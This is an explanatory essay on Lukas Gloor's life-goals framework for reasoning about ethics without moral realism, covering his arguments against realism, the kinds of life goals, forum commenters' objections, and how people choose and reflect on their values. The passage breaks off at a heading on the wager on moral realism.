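# Lukas Gloor's life-goals framework: moral reasoning without objective moral truth

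## The question the framework answers

The life-goals framework is a way of reasoning about ethics that does not assume a single true morality. It comes from Lukas Gloor's *The Life-Goals Framework*, posted on 3 February 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Gloor asks which objectives a person would organise their life around and how people with different objectives should treat one another, rather than what the true morality is.

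Gloor has written at length on the forum about metaethics and population ethics, the part of ethics that deals with how many people should exist and what their lives should be like. The framework post is the eighth of nine in a sequence against moral realism. The ninth appeared on 1 April 2022, and an overview, *Moral Anti-Realism* (2022), followed a day later. The overview also appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Most of the earlier posts argue against realism, and the last two build an alternative. The alternative also supports the case against realism, because Gloor suggests in the overview that the best argument for anti-realism may be that people can give up realism and still reason about morality fully and to their own satisfaction. If the framework left important questions unanswered, that case would be weaker.

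### What moral realism claims

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. Moral realism is the view that some of them are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, a whole society can approve of something and be mistaken. In *Debate*, a defence of realism on the same forum, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) uses the term "stance independent" for such truths and illustrates it by noting that whether a person has arms does not depend on anyone's opinion. The philosopher Paul Bloomfield, who defends a version of realism, describes moral discourse as mainly an effort to discover stance-independent moral facts, such as which actions are right or wrong.

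Moral anti-realism is the denial of moral realism, and it takes several forms. Some anti-realists think that "murder is wrong" expresses disapproval and is neither true nor false. Others think that it is meant to state a fact but fails, because no such facts exist. Gloor borrows from this second view, but adds that moral claims can still be true or false relative to a standard, once the speaker specifies which one. Gloor denies that any single standard is the right one for everybody.

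Gloor also sets a higher bar for realism than many philosophers do. Almost everyone agrees that torturing innocent children is wrong, and one could call that agreement moral realism. Gloor doesn't, because it settles none of the questions that people who already want to do good disagree about. A reader objected in the comments that anyone who grants that a world of universal torture is worse than a flourishing one has already conceded realism about at least some moral claims. Gloor replied that this is a reasonable way to use the word "worse", and restated the position that the only moral questions with a correct or knowable answer are those on which virtually everyone already agrees. Part of the dispute is about the label, but part is substantive, because a realist in Gloor's sense expects there to be a correct answer to whether it is good to create additional happy people, and Gloor does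 not.

Two kinds of realism meet this standard. One rests on irreducible normativity, the idea that some facts about what one ought to do cannot be restated in non-normative terms. Derek Parfit, its best-known recent defender, held that words cannot helpfully explain the concept of a reason, and that people grasp it by thinking thoughts that use it, such as the thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony. An anti-realist can explain the appeal of that thought by noting that almost no human is indifferent to agony. For Parfit, this explanation is incomplete because the reason is supposed to hold even for a creature that was indifferent. In *Metaethical Fanaticism (Dialogue)*, the fifth post of the sequence, Gloor (2020) remarks that this kind of realism, if true, would usually have deeper implications than the other.

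Naturalist moral realism relies only on ordinary facts, such as facts about well-being or about what people would want if they knew more. For this view, Gloor tests whether philosophically sophisticated reasoners would agree, and an appendix to the framework post gives two ways to pass. The reasoners might think about their life goals under ideal conditions and all arrive at the same one. A life goal is, roughly, an objective that someone wants for its own sake and pursues strategically in every part of life. Or, when asked for the life goal that best spells out "doing good impartially", they might all give the same well-specified answer. They would fail to do so if they rejected the question or found several incompatible answers equally defensible.

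Gloor would accept agreement on what "doing good impartially" means as moral realism, even if none of the reasoners acted on it. Such agreement would not guarantee motivation, because a reasoner could recognize the moral option without feeling motivated to choose it. Moral judgments would always motivate if the reasoners instead agreed on a single life goal.

The test, as Gloor sets it out in the opening post of the sequence, requires near-unanimity on a highly specific view that covers which beings matter, how to value creating new ones, and how to add up value in an infinite universe. The reasoners get any help they can coherently ask for, even a well-meaning superintelligent adviser. Gloor acknowledges that nobody can run such a test today, so both sides have to guess its outcome from the current state of moral philosophy.

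### Why Gloor rejects both kinds

Gloor's main argument against irreducible normativity concerns meaning. Suppose someone introduces "super-reasons", which determine what we ought to do, but adds that nobody knows which actions they favor. We might have a super-reason to clap our hands three times every Friday. Such a concept gives no guidance, and Gloor sees no reason to care about it. Realists avoid this problem by offering examples that nobody disputes, like Parfit's agony. But those examples cover only what people already accept, and they don't show how the concept extends to abortion or population ethics, where people want guidance. If realists reply that one set of principles would stand out to anyone who surveyed the whole field, they have in effect adopted the naturalist's position. Gloor therefore concludes that irreducible normativity is meaningless, pointless in practice, or practically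 equivalent to naturalist moral realism. He is more cautious at the end of the post, where he allows that Parfit's own version may escape this argument.

A supporting argument is that natural selection favoured moral intuitions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If irreducible moral facts exist, our intuitions match them either by luck or because selection somehow tracked them, and Gloor follows the philosopher Sharon Street in finding both hard to believe. A commenter on that post pointed to a good realist reply from William FitzPatrick, who argues that people can reach moral truths by training the general powers of reasoning that evolution gave us, without an evolved moral sense. Gloor had already called the evolutionary argument less than decisive, and FitzPatrick's reply weakens it further. But the reply assumes that ethics has methods worth training in, which Gloor also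 disputes.

Some people would act as though irreducible normativity were real even if they thought it probably wasn't, because they think nothing matters otherwise and so they have nothing to lose. Gloor argues that this wager begs the question because it persuades only people whose overriding aim is already to obey irreducible normativity. Anyone who cares about other people's suffering, for example, will go on caring whether or not irreducible normative facts exist. The fifth post challenges the few who do have that aim with a dialogue in which Bob asks an AI to do whatever is truly good and to ignore his own moral intuitions. The AI answers that the request does not give it enough guidance.

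Gloor argues against naturalist moral realism from disagreement among philosophers. Even utilitarians, who all judge actions by their effect on total or average welfare, have long disagreed about what welfare is and whether adding happy people to the world makes it better. Disagreement today is weak evidence about what ideal reasoners would conclude, since many sciences began in disagreement. Gloor's stronger point is that ethics has no accepted procedure for settling its disputes, and that the disputants may be asking different questions. Gloor still gives naturalist moral realism some credence, and treats the possibility as one reason for people to keep reflecting on their values.

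In the sixth post, Gloor argues that someone with only a vague idea of what moral reality contains can't be justifiably confident that it exists. He thinks justified confidence in realism has to come through confidence in a particular ethical theory, so a person who is unsure which theory is right should either be unsure about realism too or be a confident anti-realist. Many readers of the forum would find this uncomfortable, because many of them describe themselves as morally uncertain. When a commenter took the argument as an attack on moral uncertainty, Gloor replied that he was criticizing confident realism.

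Realists can say that an unclear view of something is sometimes enough to know that it exists. In Gloor's example, someone sees a large grey animal behind some bushes and cannot tell whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino, but has no doubt that an animal is there. Early chemists and mathematicians were arguably in the same position. Gloor doubts the comparison. A cave dweller who thought of "counting and things related to it" had not thereby settled whether imaginary numbers or set theory were included. Our moral concepts may be just as loose, with perhaps nothing more definite behind them.

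The most forceful realist reply in the comments on these posts rejects the demand for knowledge. The commenter argues that realism needs only a real foundation, "even if we don't understand it well", and that what philosophers would one day agree on is irrelevant. The commenter is right that a subject can be real before anyone has a theory of it. People talked successfully about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its composition. But they had samples of water to point to and test, and it is not obvious what plays that part in ethics beyond the cases on which everyone agrees. Gloor's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. A morally uncertain realist owes some evidence that the hard questions have answers, but that evidence need not be a finished ethical theory.

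### Real but under-defined

Gloor thinks giving up moral realism is different from giving up belief in God. Atheists usually put nothing in God's place, but in his view morality keeps its structure without realism, and people stay interested in it. The overview's slogan for this is that morality is "real" but under-defined. A question is under-defined when more than one answer is defensible but some answers are not.

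Gloor illustrates the idea with a well-known drawing that viewers can see as a duck or a rabbit. Neither reading is the right one, but someone who has settled on the duck can still say false things about it, such as that its beak is fully closed. In a more everyday case, a sprinter and a marathon runner can each defensibly claim to be the fitter of the two. Even if they knew everything about each other's bodies, both could still be right, because the word "fitness" does not specify how much speed should count against endurance. By contrast, two doctors who disagree about a patient's blood pressure can settle the matter by measuring it.

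It is also far from "anything goes". Someone who is out of breath after one flight of stairs cannot claim to be fitter than either athlete. And once people define fitness, for instance as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, the question of who is fitter has a definite answer, which they can get wrong. Gloor makes the same point about doing good impartially, which clearly has little to do with sorting pebbles or putting cheese on the moon. Several accounts of it remain after the absurd ones are ruled out, and choosing among them takes a judgment call.

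People in a moral dispute, such as one about eating meat, generally think they are disagreeing about a single question and that somebody is wrong. As an animal advocate, Gloor took morality to be about making the world better for every being that matters, but found that many people thought of it as norms for living together peacefully, which need not include animals. For a long time Gloor assumed that one side had failed to understand what morality is, and only later came to suspect that the two sides were answering different questions. The fitness example shows only that a subject can have structure without having a single right answer. Whether ethics is such a subject depends on the arguments about convergence.

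An anti-realist can sometimes show people that they are wrong by their own standards. In other cases, a person's choices may be outrageous without involving any mistake in reasoning. Gloor admits that this limitation is frustrating but adds, as consolation, that calling such people objectively wrong has seldom changed their minds.

### What a replacement has to provide

People who stop looking for the true morality still have to decide what to live for and how to live with others who have decided differently. A replacement for the true morality has to help with both problems. It also has to allow for people being wrong about their values, since otherwise they would have little reason to reflect on them.

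Gloor proposes three standards for such a replacement and believes that the life-goals framework meets them. It should be relevant, meaning that it deals with what matters to people by their own judgment. It should be clear, meaning that it uses no confused terms, though some of its terms may stay vague. And it should be complete, meaning that people can use it to ask any meaningful question about how to live or act. Completeness is the hardest to establish. Gloor expects critics to say that the framework misses some facet of moral realism, and concedes that nobody can express irreducible normativity within it. He replies that questions about irreducible normativity have no clear meaning, so leaving them out loses nothing. Readers who were not persuaded by the argument about super-reasons have no reason to accept that defence, and will find that the framework leaves out the question they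 care about most.

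## What a life goal is, and the kinds Gloor distinguishes

Gloor defines a life goal as "a terminal objective toward which someone has successfully adopted an optimizing mindset." He introduced a new term because philosophers already use words like "preferences" and "idealized values" in loaded ways. The main difference between life goals and those concepts is that a person can lack a life goal.

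### The definition

An objective is anything a person wants to achieve. Most objectives involve either changing something outside the person's own thoughts or living up to a role or an ideal. An objective is terminal if the person wants it for its own sake, which can depend on how they see it. A hedonist, who thinks only happiness matters in the end, would say they want a close relationship because it will make them happy. Someone else might care about that particular relationship for its own sake. The two might behave much the same way, so an observer could have trouble telling which of them has the terminal objective.

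A person with the optimizing mindset guards their objective, and their intention to pursue it, against change. They care about it in every area of life, not only during working hours or within one role. They also look for better ways to pursue it, for example by improving their skills or changing their habits of mind.

Gloor doesn't require a person with this mindset to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of consistency conditions under which an agent's choices amount to maximizing the expected value of some quantity. Decision theorists often require this of rational agents, but Gloor suspects that the axioms may not hold for some life goals. The person also doesn't need a theory of strategy, only an intuitive grasp of it. Nor does the mindset have to be fanatical. Someone whose life goal is a lifelong marriage, and whose spouse has almost certainly died in a plane crash, doesn't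 have to spend the rest of their life searching islands for survivors. Their goal can include a fallback, such as living in a way that would have made their spouse proud.

Gloor's definition includes the word "successfully" because people deceive themselves. Someone might sincerely believe that they live to help the poor when most of what they do serves their own comfort and reputation. Gloor would say that this person is optimizing for the belief that they care, while subconsciously pursuing basic needs. He is gentler with people who notice their failings and regret them. Having a life goal is a matter of degree, he writes, and the intention counts for something even if the person lacks the willpower to act on it efficiently. How much it should count depends on why anyone is asking. Because people can deceive themselves, asking them whether they have a life goal is not a reliable way to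 find out.

### Life goals and life plans

Gloor contrasts life goals with life plans, which are objectives that people pursue without an optimizing mindset, usually to satisfy particular needs. An academic career, for example, may satisfy someone's curiosity and need for status. In his main example, saving lives is the life plan of a doctor who cares deeply about saving people at the hospital but never asks which career would save the most lives or considers donating to organizations that fight poverty abroad. The distinction depends on how a person cares about an objective, so this doctor may well save more people than someone who has made saving lives a life goal but is bad at it. Other life plans are shallower, such as when someone mostly likes the idea of caring about a cause, or likes other people to see that they care.

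The psychology behind this comes largely from Kaj Sotala, whose series of posts models the mind as a collection of subsystems. Each subsystem has its own strategies for meeting some need, and a person's beliefs, emotional reactions and even self-image can be part of those strategies. In a 2016 paper that Gloor quotes, Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that generalize over situations in which a person was rewarded, and that the person then values these concepts for their own sake. A child whose parents praise her for sharing might come to value generosity itself.

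On Gloor's account, life goals and life plans have the same origin, but someone with a life goal tries to separate success at the objective from their reasons for adopting it. For example, someone might start volunteering at a charity partly for the company. While volunteering is a life plan, she has little reason to mind if the charity achieves nothing, as long as she enjoys the people. Once the charity's mission becomes her life goal, she would mind a great deal, and she might leave her friends there for an organization that does the work better. In Gloor's description, the part of her mind that does rational planning has come to identify with the goal more than with her needs. A life goal can still be about a person's own needs, if they set out to meet them in a systematic and farsighted way.

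People are more likely to take this step if the objective fits their self-image, if they like consistency, or if they are scrupulous or regard something as sacred, so that other desires seem less important. Gloor also thinks that people are unlikely to protect a new identity if it starts to hurt them as soon as they try it.

Because the two have the same origin, there is no sharp line between them, and even very dedicated people may abandon a life goal under enough pressure, with Gloor mentioning burnout and torture. A commenter, MichaelStJules, wondered whether torture gives its victim a new and urgent life goal, to make it stop, but doubted that someone so desperate could think strategically about it. Gloor finds it more natural to say that the person's needs have overridden their long-term planning. The experience may still lead to a new life goal later, perhaps one that puts great weight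 on preventing suffering. People who have burned out may also decide to look after themselves better so that they can keep pursuing their original goal.

People usually regard a change of life plan as part of growing up or moving on. Changing a life goal is more disruptive because the person had built their identity around it, and they may later feel that their past self was somebody else. Gloor even says that, judged by the old goal, any replacement is a failure to preserve it. Several commenters had trouble with this part of the definition.

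Having a life goal is optional. Life goals can make people more satisfied, but they also bring responsibility, daily stress and the possibility of failure. Gloor still admires them, because he thinks that they add meaning and that without people who have them, crude incentives would determine the world's direction. In *Population Ethics Without Axiology*, a follow-up from August 2022, he allows for life goals that have nothing to do with morality, and encourages readers who think that life goals are up to the individual to embrace that belief.

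### Goals for oneself and for others

Gloor classifies each life goal in three ways. The most familiar distinction is between self-oriented goals, which concern a person's own well-being or achievements, and other-regarding goals, which are about doing things for others. Wanting to become a great pianist is self-oriented, and wanting to give one's children a good life is other-regarding. Some other-regarding goals are also morality-inspired, meaning they aim at what is good for others from an impartial point of view. A goal of reducing poverty wherever it is worst would qualify, but the parent's goal doesn't because it isn't impartial.

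MichaelStJules pointed out that some goals don't fit the definition of a morality-inspired goal, even though the people who have them would call them moral. Some people care morally about nature, beauty, or the survival of a species apart from the value of its individual members. Others believe that they have special duties to their family or community. The commenter also asked where to put a goal that concerns neither the self nor other people. Gloor replied that he had not explicitly meant the distinction to be exhaustive, but that it seemed nearly exhaustive to him. He argued that everything people do is self-oriented in some sense, and that people are altruistic if what gives their life meaning includes helping others. On this view, life goals are self-oriented by default, and some are also other-regarding. This reply covers every case, but only by using "self-oriented" so broadly that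 it applies even to someone who devotes their life to preserving a coral reef for its beauty.

The same commenter had a related worry about the word "achieve". If a life goal is something to achieve, its holder apparently has to be involved in achieving it, which makes every life goal at least a little self-oriented. An altruist might then prefer that others help with the altruist's own project, even when those people could do more good elsewhere. MichaelStJules sees something similar in moral rules that forbid causing harm even to prevent greater harm. A goal of minimizing the harm one personally causes seems more self-oriented than a goal of minimizing harm in general, because it looks like a concern with keeping one's own hands clean.

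Gloor answered that he hadn't intended the word to imply personal involvement. For some life goals, he said, achieving the goal may mean stepping aside for someone who can do the job better, which reminded him of a recent forum post, "I want to be replaced". This answer works well for goals about the state of the world. If someone wants fewer people to die of malaria, it makes no difference who prevents the deaths. The answer works less well for a goal such as being a good person, because nobody can be a good person on someone else's behalf. Gloor accepts that this goal is both self-oriented and other-regarding.

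### Directly and indirectly specified goals

A life goal is directly specified if the person already understands what the objective is, as with reducing the number of animals that suffer on farms. An indirectly specified goal gives a method for working out the objective. Gloor's example is to act on whatever one would conclude after thinking about one's goals at length, in ideal circumstances for philosophy. He calls this type of goal "deferring to moral reflection". It is a placeholder for people who expect their better-informed selves would choose a better objective than any they could come up with today.

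The distinction matters because many effective altruists worry about "value lock-in", which means committing to a fixed, well-specified objective that may turn out to be bad. Gloor argues that only directly specified goals amount to lock-in in the usual sense, so people with an indirectly specified goal can guard it against change, as his framework recommends, without this kind of lock-in. They have committed to a method, and they can change their minds completely about what to aim for if the method leads them there.

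A person who commits only to a method has still fixed something, but Gloor considers this unavoidable. Refusing to commit even to a method would not make them more objective or keep more options open. It would leave their aims under-defined, because they could not tell whether a new opinion improved on the old one. The worry about lock-in is therefore a reason to avoid directly specified goals, but not life goals in general. Gloor takes no position in the framework post on whether directly or indirectly specified goals are better.

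### Outcomes and trajectories

Someone with an outcome-focused life goal wants to maximize something, such as days of happiness, or minimize something, such as days of suffering. Gloor thinks that optimizing for outcomes inevitably turns the near future into a means to an end. Suppose a person wants to maximize the number of happy days in their life. If there is any chance of extending human life indefinitely, nearly all the days at stake lie in the far future, so the next few decades matter mainly for improving the odds of living that long. The person may have to give up many pleasures now for a future self they can barely imagine. This can feel like living for someone else, even though in theory the goal is completely selfish.

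Gloor also uses this case to argue against the idea that pleasure is the right goal for everyone. To be good at maximizing their pleasure over a lifetime, people have to separate the part of themselves that plans from the part that wants pleasure now. Doing so shows that they can care about something other than present pleasure, but it leaves open whether they will use that ability to pursue future pleasure or something else.

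A trajectory-based life goal is at least partly about how a person lives along the way. The person tries to maintain a state that gives their life meaning, such as having a certain character or living up to a role. Gloor's example is Achilles, whose life goal was arguably to be the bravest warrior. Achilles jumps into any battle without hesitation. This would be foolish if he were trying to maximize his fame, because he would need to survive enough battles to make a name for himself and should at least briefly consider whether a given fight was worth the risk. His behaviour makes more sense if he is trying to act as he imagines the bravest warrior would, without stopping to calculate the risk.

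Being a good partner or parent is a similar goal. A good parent tries to bring about good outcomes for the child, but there is no score to maximize. Gloor suggests that people with such goals imagine a judge of character and try to act, day by day, in ways the judge would approve of. The judge would look at results, and also at how the person reasoned and what kind of person they were. The verdict might be closer to a pass or fail than to a score.

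Gloor says that he is not entirely satisfied with this account and has not yet distilled the idea well. He points out that a person could try their best to live up to the ideal of a lazy person with no willpower, which would be a strange thing to call a life goal. He responds that the ideal has to be sufficiently ambitious, and perhaps that the role model has to care about things outside their own thoughts. This excludes the lazy person, but it seems to be an extra condition, because the original definition doesn't mention ambition.

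Achilles also fits poorly with the requirement to look for better ways to pursue the goal. If he thought strategically about bravery, he would be less like the warrior he admires. He could still train his body and steel his nerves, which may be all the optimizing his goal allows.

### Guarding a goal against change

A commenter called kokotajlod, who otherwise liked the post, asked why the definition requires a person with a life goal to care about preventing changes to it. The other two parts of the optimizing mindset already imply this in most cases. Someone who wants to end factory farming and thinks strategically has a reason to keep that goal, because factory farming is less likely to end if they stop caring. Writers on artificial intelligence call this kind of aim a convergent instrumental goal, because it is useful for almost any final goal. The commenter would have put the opposite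 clause in the definition, to allow for people who are relaxed about certain changes. For example, someone might fall in love, have many long and honest conversations with their partner, and come out of them with a different goal. Kokotajlod argued that a person who is happy to accept that possibility can still have a life goal today.

Gloor said this made sense to him and offered two ways to accommodate it. The first is an indirectly specified goal that gives weight to reflection, so that changing one's mind after honest thought counts as progress toward the goal. He conceded that the commenter probably had a different case in mind, since people with such goals aren't fully confident in their current best guess. The second is a goal with a stable core and flexible parts. For instance, a fanatical utilitarian might decide in advance that if they ever fall in love, they may start to care partly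 about something other than utilitarianism. Gloor admitted that this would also put the utilitarian part of the goal at greater risk.

When MichaelStJules made a suggestion similar to the first of these, kokotajlod called it a "clunky workaround". Most people with what we would ordinarily call life goals wouldn't mind if harmless kinds of reflection changed them. It would be unnatural to describe all of these people as having a further life goal of being someone who reflects. Gloor saw the point, and added that a goal with a clause allowing changes that come about in reasonable, common-sense ways would still be a life goal, and that such a clause might protect people from fanaticism.

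MichaelStJules then asked whether the definition itself should be looser, and noted that there has to be a limit. If someone resolves to pursue an objective only until they no longer feel like it, they have a whim, not a life goal. But it is hard to say where the limit is, or in what sense people still want something for its own sake if they are willing to stop wanting it.

The objection seems right, and the simplest fix is to require people to guard their goals only against changes they would not endorse. They would resist losing a goal to burnout, flattery or social pressure, but not to a good argument. This fits ordinary cases better, and Gloor's own concession comes close to it. Under this change, replacing a life goal would no longer always be a failure by the standards of the old one. A directly specified goal would also no longer have to involve value lock-in, because its holder could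 understand the objective fully and still be open to giving it up for good reasons.

### Whether animals can have life goals

In the same discussion, Gloor said that non-human animals don't have life goals, though he thinks helping them is still good. MichaelStJules was less sure and checked the claim against each part of the definition. The best candidates for animal life goals were the welfare of offspring and a high position in a social hierarchy. These might count as life goals for many social or child-rearing animals, or only for the most intelligent, such as some primates, whales, crows, parrots and elephants.

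Animals come fairly close to meeting several of the conditions. Animal parents appear to find caring for their young rewarding in itself, and the commenter recalled a case of a grandmother primate who berated her daughter for neglecting an infant, which might mean the grandmother had some idea of parental responsibility. Animals can also care about their offspring in more than one setting. Cows dislike being separated from their calves, and other animals gather food for young that are somewhere else, although they may forget about them in the meantime. Gloor requires a person to decide that an objective is worth organizing their life around, but he allows that this may feel more like being unable to imagine acting otherwise than like making a decision. Many human parents never consider neglecting their children, and MichaelStJules would not want a definition that excluded them, which makes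 it harder to exclude animals for the same reason.

Animals do worse on the optimizing mindset. Many will adopt a better method if they stumble on it, but the commenter guessed that none tries to think of one. Guarding a goal is even harder for them. An animal may be distressed when it loses its young, but this is different from not wanting to become indifferent to them, and MichaelStJules suspects that few or no animals can consider becoming indifferent. All of this is speculative, as the commenter said of the primate case. But it gives a reason to keep the requirement to guard one's goals, which kokotajlod wanted to drop as redundant. Without it, the case against life goals in animals would depend mostly on whether they look for better methods, and some primates and crows can plan and reason about causes well enough that this is hard to judge.

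## How a person chooses a life goal

Gloor thinks people choose life goals much as they choose what to do at the weekend. They imagine the futures open to them and look for one they feel comfortable choosing. He calls this "planning mode". The account comes from his own introspection, so readers can check it only against their own experience.

### Planning mode

Gloor's smallest example is choosing whether to spend a winter weekend skiing or at home. He considers only the options that occur to him. Because he has no fixed list of criteria for scoring them, he pictures each weekend in turn. Staying in would be warm and carefree, though he might worry about missing out. Skiing would be fun and might leave him with lasting memories, but he would also be cold, queue for the lifts and eat in overcrowded restaurants.

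The choice is hard because Gloor wants to be comfortable and also wants to lead an active life. More facts would not settle it, since he probably already knows which weekend would contain more discomfort. He resolves the conflict by redescribing the options until one of them seems clearly right. To settle on skiing, he might redescribe "warm and cozy" as "lazy and boring", and being cold as a chance to train his resilience. He knows he has found the right decision when he no longer fears that it isn't really his own, for instance that he is giving in to social pressure or acting on impulse.

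Gloor admits that this ability makes it easy to rationalize, but it also helps people stick to their values when they face temptation. He also concludes that nothing fixes in advance whether a pull, such as a wish for adventure or for children, is a bias or a fundamental value. That depends on the person's other motives and on the kind of person they think they are.

Choosing a career works similarly, with more at stake. Some people want to work as little as possible and spend the time with their families, and others want to get rich, study the cosmos or do some moral good. Novelists, social workers and Navy SEALs tend to have different characters, and Gloor thinks there is obviously no objectively correct career. But once someone settles on a criterion, they can reason objectively about which careers meet it. The careers organization 80,000 Hours does this for social impact.

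People choose a life goal by comparing the future they would have with it to the future they would have with another goal, or with none. This takes more than judging how strangers should behave in thought experiments. Peter Singer, for example, argues that if we would make a sacrifice to save a child drowning in front of us, we should also give up luxuries to help people far away. Someone can accept this in the abstract for years, but to make helping others a life goal, they have to imagine being a person who wants to do good and lives accordingly.

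In Gloor's framework, a person judges a life goal by how satisfied they are with the decision now, as they commit to it and think about their future. They don't have to predict that the goal will make them happier than any alternative. Altruism can pass this test despite being demanding, because it gives people a sense of purpose and responsibility. A test of predicted happiness would also assume an answer to something the person is still trying to decide, which is how much happiness matters. The trouble with Gloor's test is that reframing can also produce the feeling of satisfaction. His safeguard is that the person should have no lingering fear that the choice isn't their own, but someone who is good at rationalizing might not feel that fear.

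### A billion years or an ordinary lifespan

Suppose someone is deciding whether to organize their life around surviving for a billion years, or to enjoy life as it comes without worrying much about dying this century. They have to consider the mindset the first goal requires, as well as how attractive living that long may sound. As with the goal of maximizing happy days, the next few decades would matter mainly for how they affected the person's chances of survival, so the person could no longer rely on their gut feeling about how well their life was going. Gloor thinks people with a lot of foresight, or a bit of a "prepper mentality", might enjoy living this way. People who are happiest living moment by moment would probably find it off-putting.

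The same person could end up committed to longevity or indifferent to it, depending on which attitude grows stronger. If they commit to longevity, what seemed "complicated and demanding" can come to seem "difficult but meaningful". If they decide they don't care about living that long, they can focus on the freedom this gives them, and may come to value that freedom for its own sake. Gloor notes that a Buddhist or Epicurean attitude to death can feel liberating, and that some people feel the same about not having children.

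Gloor takes such cases to show that even what is good for oneself is under-defined. A critic could answer that they show only how people come to accept their decisions. The longer life may still have been better for the person who talked themselves out of wanting it. Gloor can resist this objection only by adding a premise he states elsewhere in the post, that what is good for someone has to appeal to them by their own lights.

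### The costs, and goals that seem ill-inspired

A life goal focused on outcomes can bring stress and a risk of failure. It can also alienate people from their own needs, since natural selection did not shape human minds for such goals. Gloor points to detective films, where the best officers often have the worst private lives because they are obsessed with solving the crime. In the television series *The Americans*, two Russian spies pose as a married American couple, and their communist convictions lead them to kill people and deceive their own children. Gloor weighs these drawbacks against the meaning and direction that life goals provide.

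Some life goals seem to be mistakes, such as those based on false beliefs or bad arguments. Other cases are less clear, because it is hard to say exactly what makes an identity unhealthily limiting. Gloor considers a woman with agoraphobia whose life goal is essentially to spend happy moments close to her house. Her goal seems to be a way of coping rather than what she truly wants. The Bride in the film *Kill Bill* devotes herself to revenge, which sounds unhealthy, but Bill had shot her in the face and killed people she loved. And someone who wants to live for a billion years might think that everyone who accepts a natural death is limiting themselves.

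Gloor leans heavily toward respecting people's life goals. He begins to doubt whether to take a goal at face value if its holder hasn't considered the alternatives and couldn't explain why others would caution against it, especially if the goal causes distress or stops people from flourishing. He concedes in a footnote that "flourishing" may bring in a moral standard separate from life goals. This is a difficulty for his view because, if some goals are bad for the people who hold them, whatever those people think, then part of ethics doesn't depend on what people themselves find appealing. Gloor says he wants to think more about this.

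### Whether different goals can all be right

Gloor gives two reasons to expect people's life goals to differ. First, he argues, if everyone had the same goal, a person's psychology, experiences and relationships couldn't matter for how they should live, which seems wrong. He cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who objected that utilitarianism treats people as only a means of producing the best overall result, and so alienates them from the projects they most identify with. Second, people's life plans obviously differ, and people form life goals by the same psychological process as life plans.

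The first reason is weaker than it looks, because people with the same goal can still have good reasons to live differently. If two people both want to reduce disease as much as possible, one might do best as a nurse and the other as a statistician. A realist can also accept everything Gloor says about psychology. People also disagree about history and medicine, and they form their true and false beliefs with the same minds, but nobody concludes that all of those beliefs are equally good. We would expect life goals to vary if Gloor is right, but also if many people are mistaken about what to live for.

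So the argument relies on the case against realism in the earlier posts. Gloor more or less says this when he writes that the framework post contains no direct normative arguments, and that life goals are what is left once he has rejected the other ways morality could work.

### What a wiser self would value

Someone who has compared their possible futures may still suspect that a wiser version of themselves would choose differently. Gloor addresses this in the ninth post, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022). He doesn't think his past changes of mind about morality were random, and he wants to explain what he was getting right. He answers that people can be right or wrong about their idealized values, meaning what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed.

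Gloor imagines a procedure for reflecting on one's values. In his favourite version, a person stays somewhere like a mansion by a forest lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser, while the outside world is paused. The adviser can simulate copies of the person, for example to find out what they would have valued if they had read Derek Parfit after discovering LessWrong instead of before. The person decides how to use these resources and when to stop, then gives the adviser a precise statement of their values.

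A person can choose a life goal in a more open-minded or a more conservative way. An open-minded person tries to learn as much as possible before settling on anything. A conservative person already has convictions, which are opinions about values that they guard against change. They reflect within the limits these convictions set. Gloor thinks almost nobody should be at either extreme. Even the most open-minded person has to form convictions eventually, or their reflection would never produce an answer.

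If idealized values are there to be discovered, a person would reach the same conclusion each time they went through the procedure. If people partly create their values, there may be no single conclusion to reach. Someone might understand every argument and still find that no option stands out, or small changes in the setup might lead them to very different conclusions, each of which they would hold with confidence. Gloor thinks people both discover and create their values, but underestimate how much they have to create. He doesn't mind if someone's values are under-defined, as long as that person would not want to reflect differently once they understood that this could happen.

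### Reflection needs judgment from the start

Planning the stay at the mansion already requires decisions that could affect the outcome. A person who reflects alone for years may become lonely, but any companions will influence them. The person also has to decide whether to enhance their intelligence, and whether they would trust who they became. With the world on pause, there are no poor people to help and no factory farms to close, so they may be less likely to build their identity around an urgent cause. Gloor says reflecting there might feel more like writing the novel one had always wanted to write than like having a mission.

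The procedure can also go wrong. Someone might ask for a simulation to learn about kinds of pleasure, and come out centuries later having forgotten their ideals. Or they might taste a candy so delicious that they would give up all their other values for more of it. This could feel to them like being convinced by a moral argument.

Gloor asks why people who trust themselves to arrange their own moral reflection, including experiments on simulated copies of themselves, shouldn't also trust some of their moral views. Most of us are more familiar with basic moral questions than with designing such experiments. He acknowledges that people who would make mistakes during reflection can also make them by committing now. The argument therefore shows that reflection isn't automatically the safe choice, but it doesn't show that committing early is safer.

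Gloor draws here on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which criticizes the view that a person's idealized self has authority over what they should value. People can make mistakes about how to achieve what they already value, but an idealized version of themselves has only the authority they choose to give it. At some point, Carlsmith writes, "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now." Someone who postpones all other choices until after reflection has still chosen to trust the reflection procedure over their own moral intuitions.

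Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, poses a dilemma about creating oneself. If a person's new values are continuous with the old ones, they don't seem to be changing themselves. If the new values are discontinuous, it is hard to see how the old self could be responsible for them. Planning mode fits better with continuity, since people choose by rearranging motives they already have. On that reading, "create" is a strong word for what Gloor describes, which is closer to deciding which existing motives to build a life around.

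### When to keep reflecting

Gloor thinks there is no single right time to stop reflecting, but he distinguishes good reasons from bad ones. People should keep reflecting if they have tried to form an opinion and are still unsure, or if they expect science and philosophy to change how they see their options. Societies have often done terrible things without noticing, which suggests that we may be doing so too. But Gloor also notes that Jeremy Bentham, writing in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, already opposed slavery, supported equal rights for women and cared about animals.

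Gloor thinks that other people's different moral intuitions are a bad reason to keep reflecting, since an anti-realist should expect them. The feeling that everything is still a bit arbitrary is also a bad reason, because it may never go away for people who don't practise forming their own views. People have good reason to commit early if they can't help being convinced and understand the alternatives well, or if they don't trust themselves to avoid unwanted changes during reflection. Gloor rejects the argument that anti-realists may commit early because they can't be wrong about their values. He also doesn't think people need to hurry just because rational agents are supposed to have precise preferences.

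### The wager on moral realism

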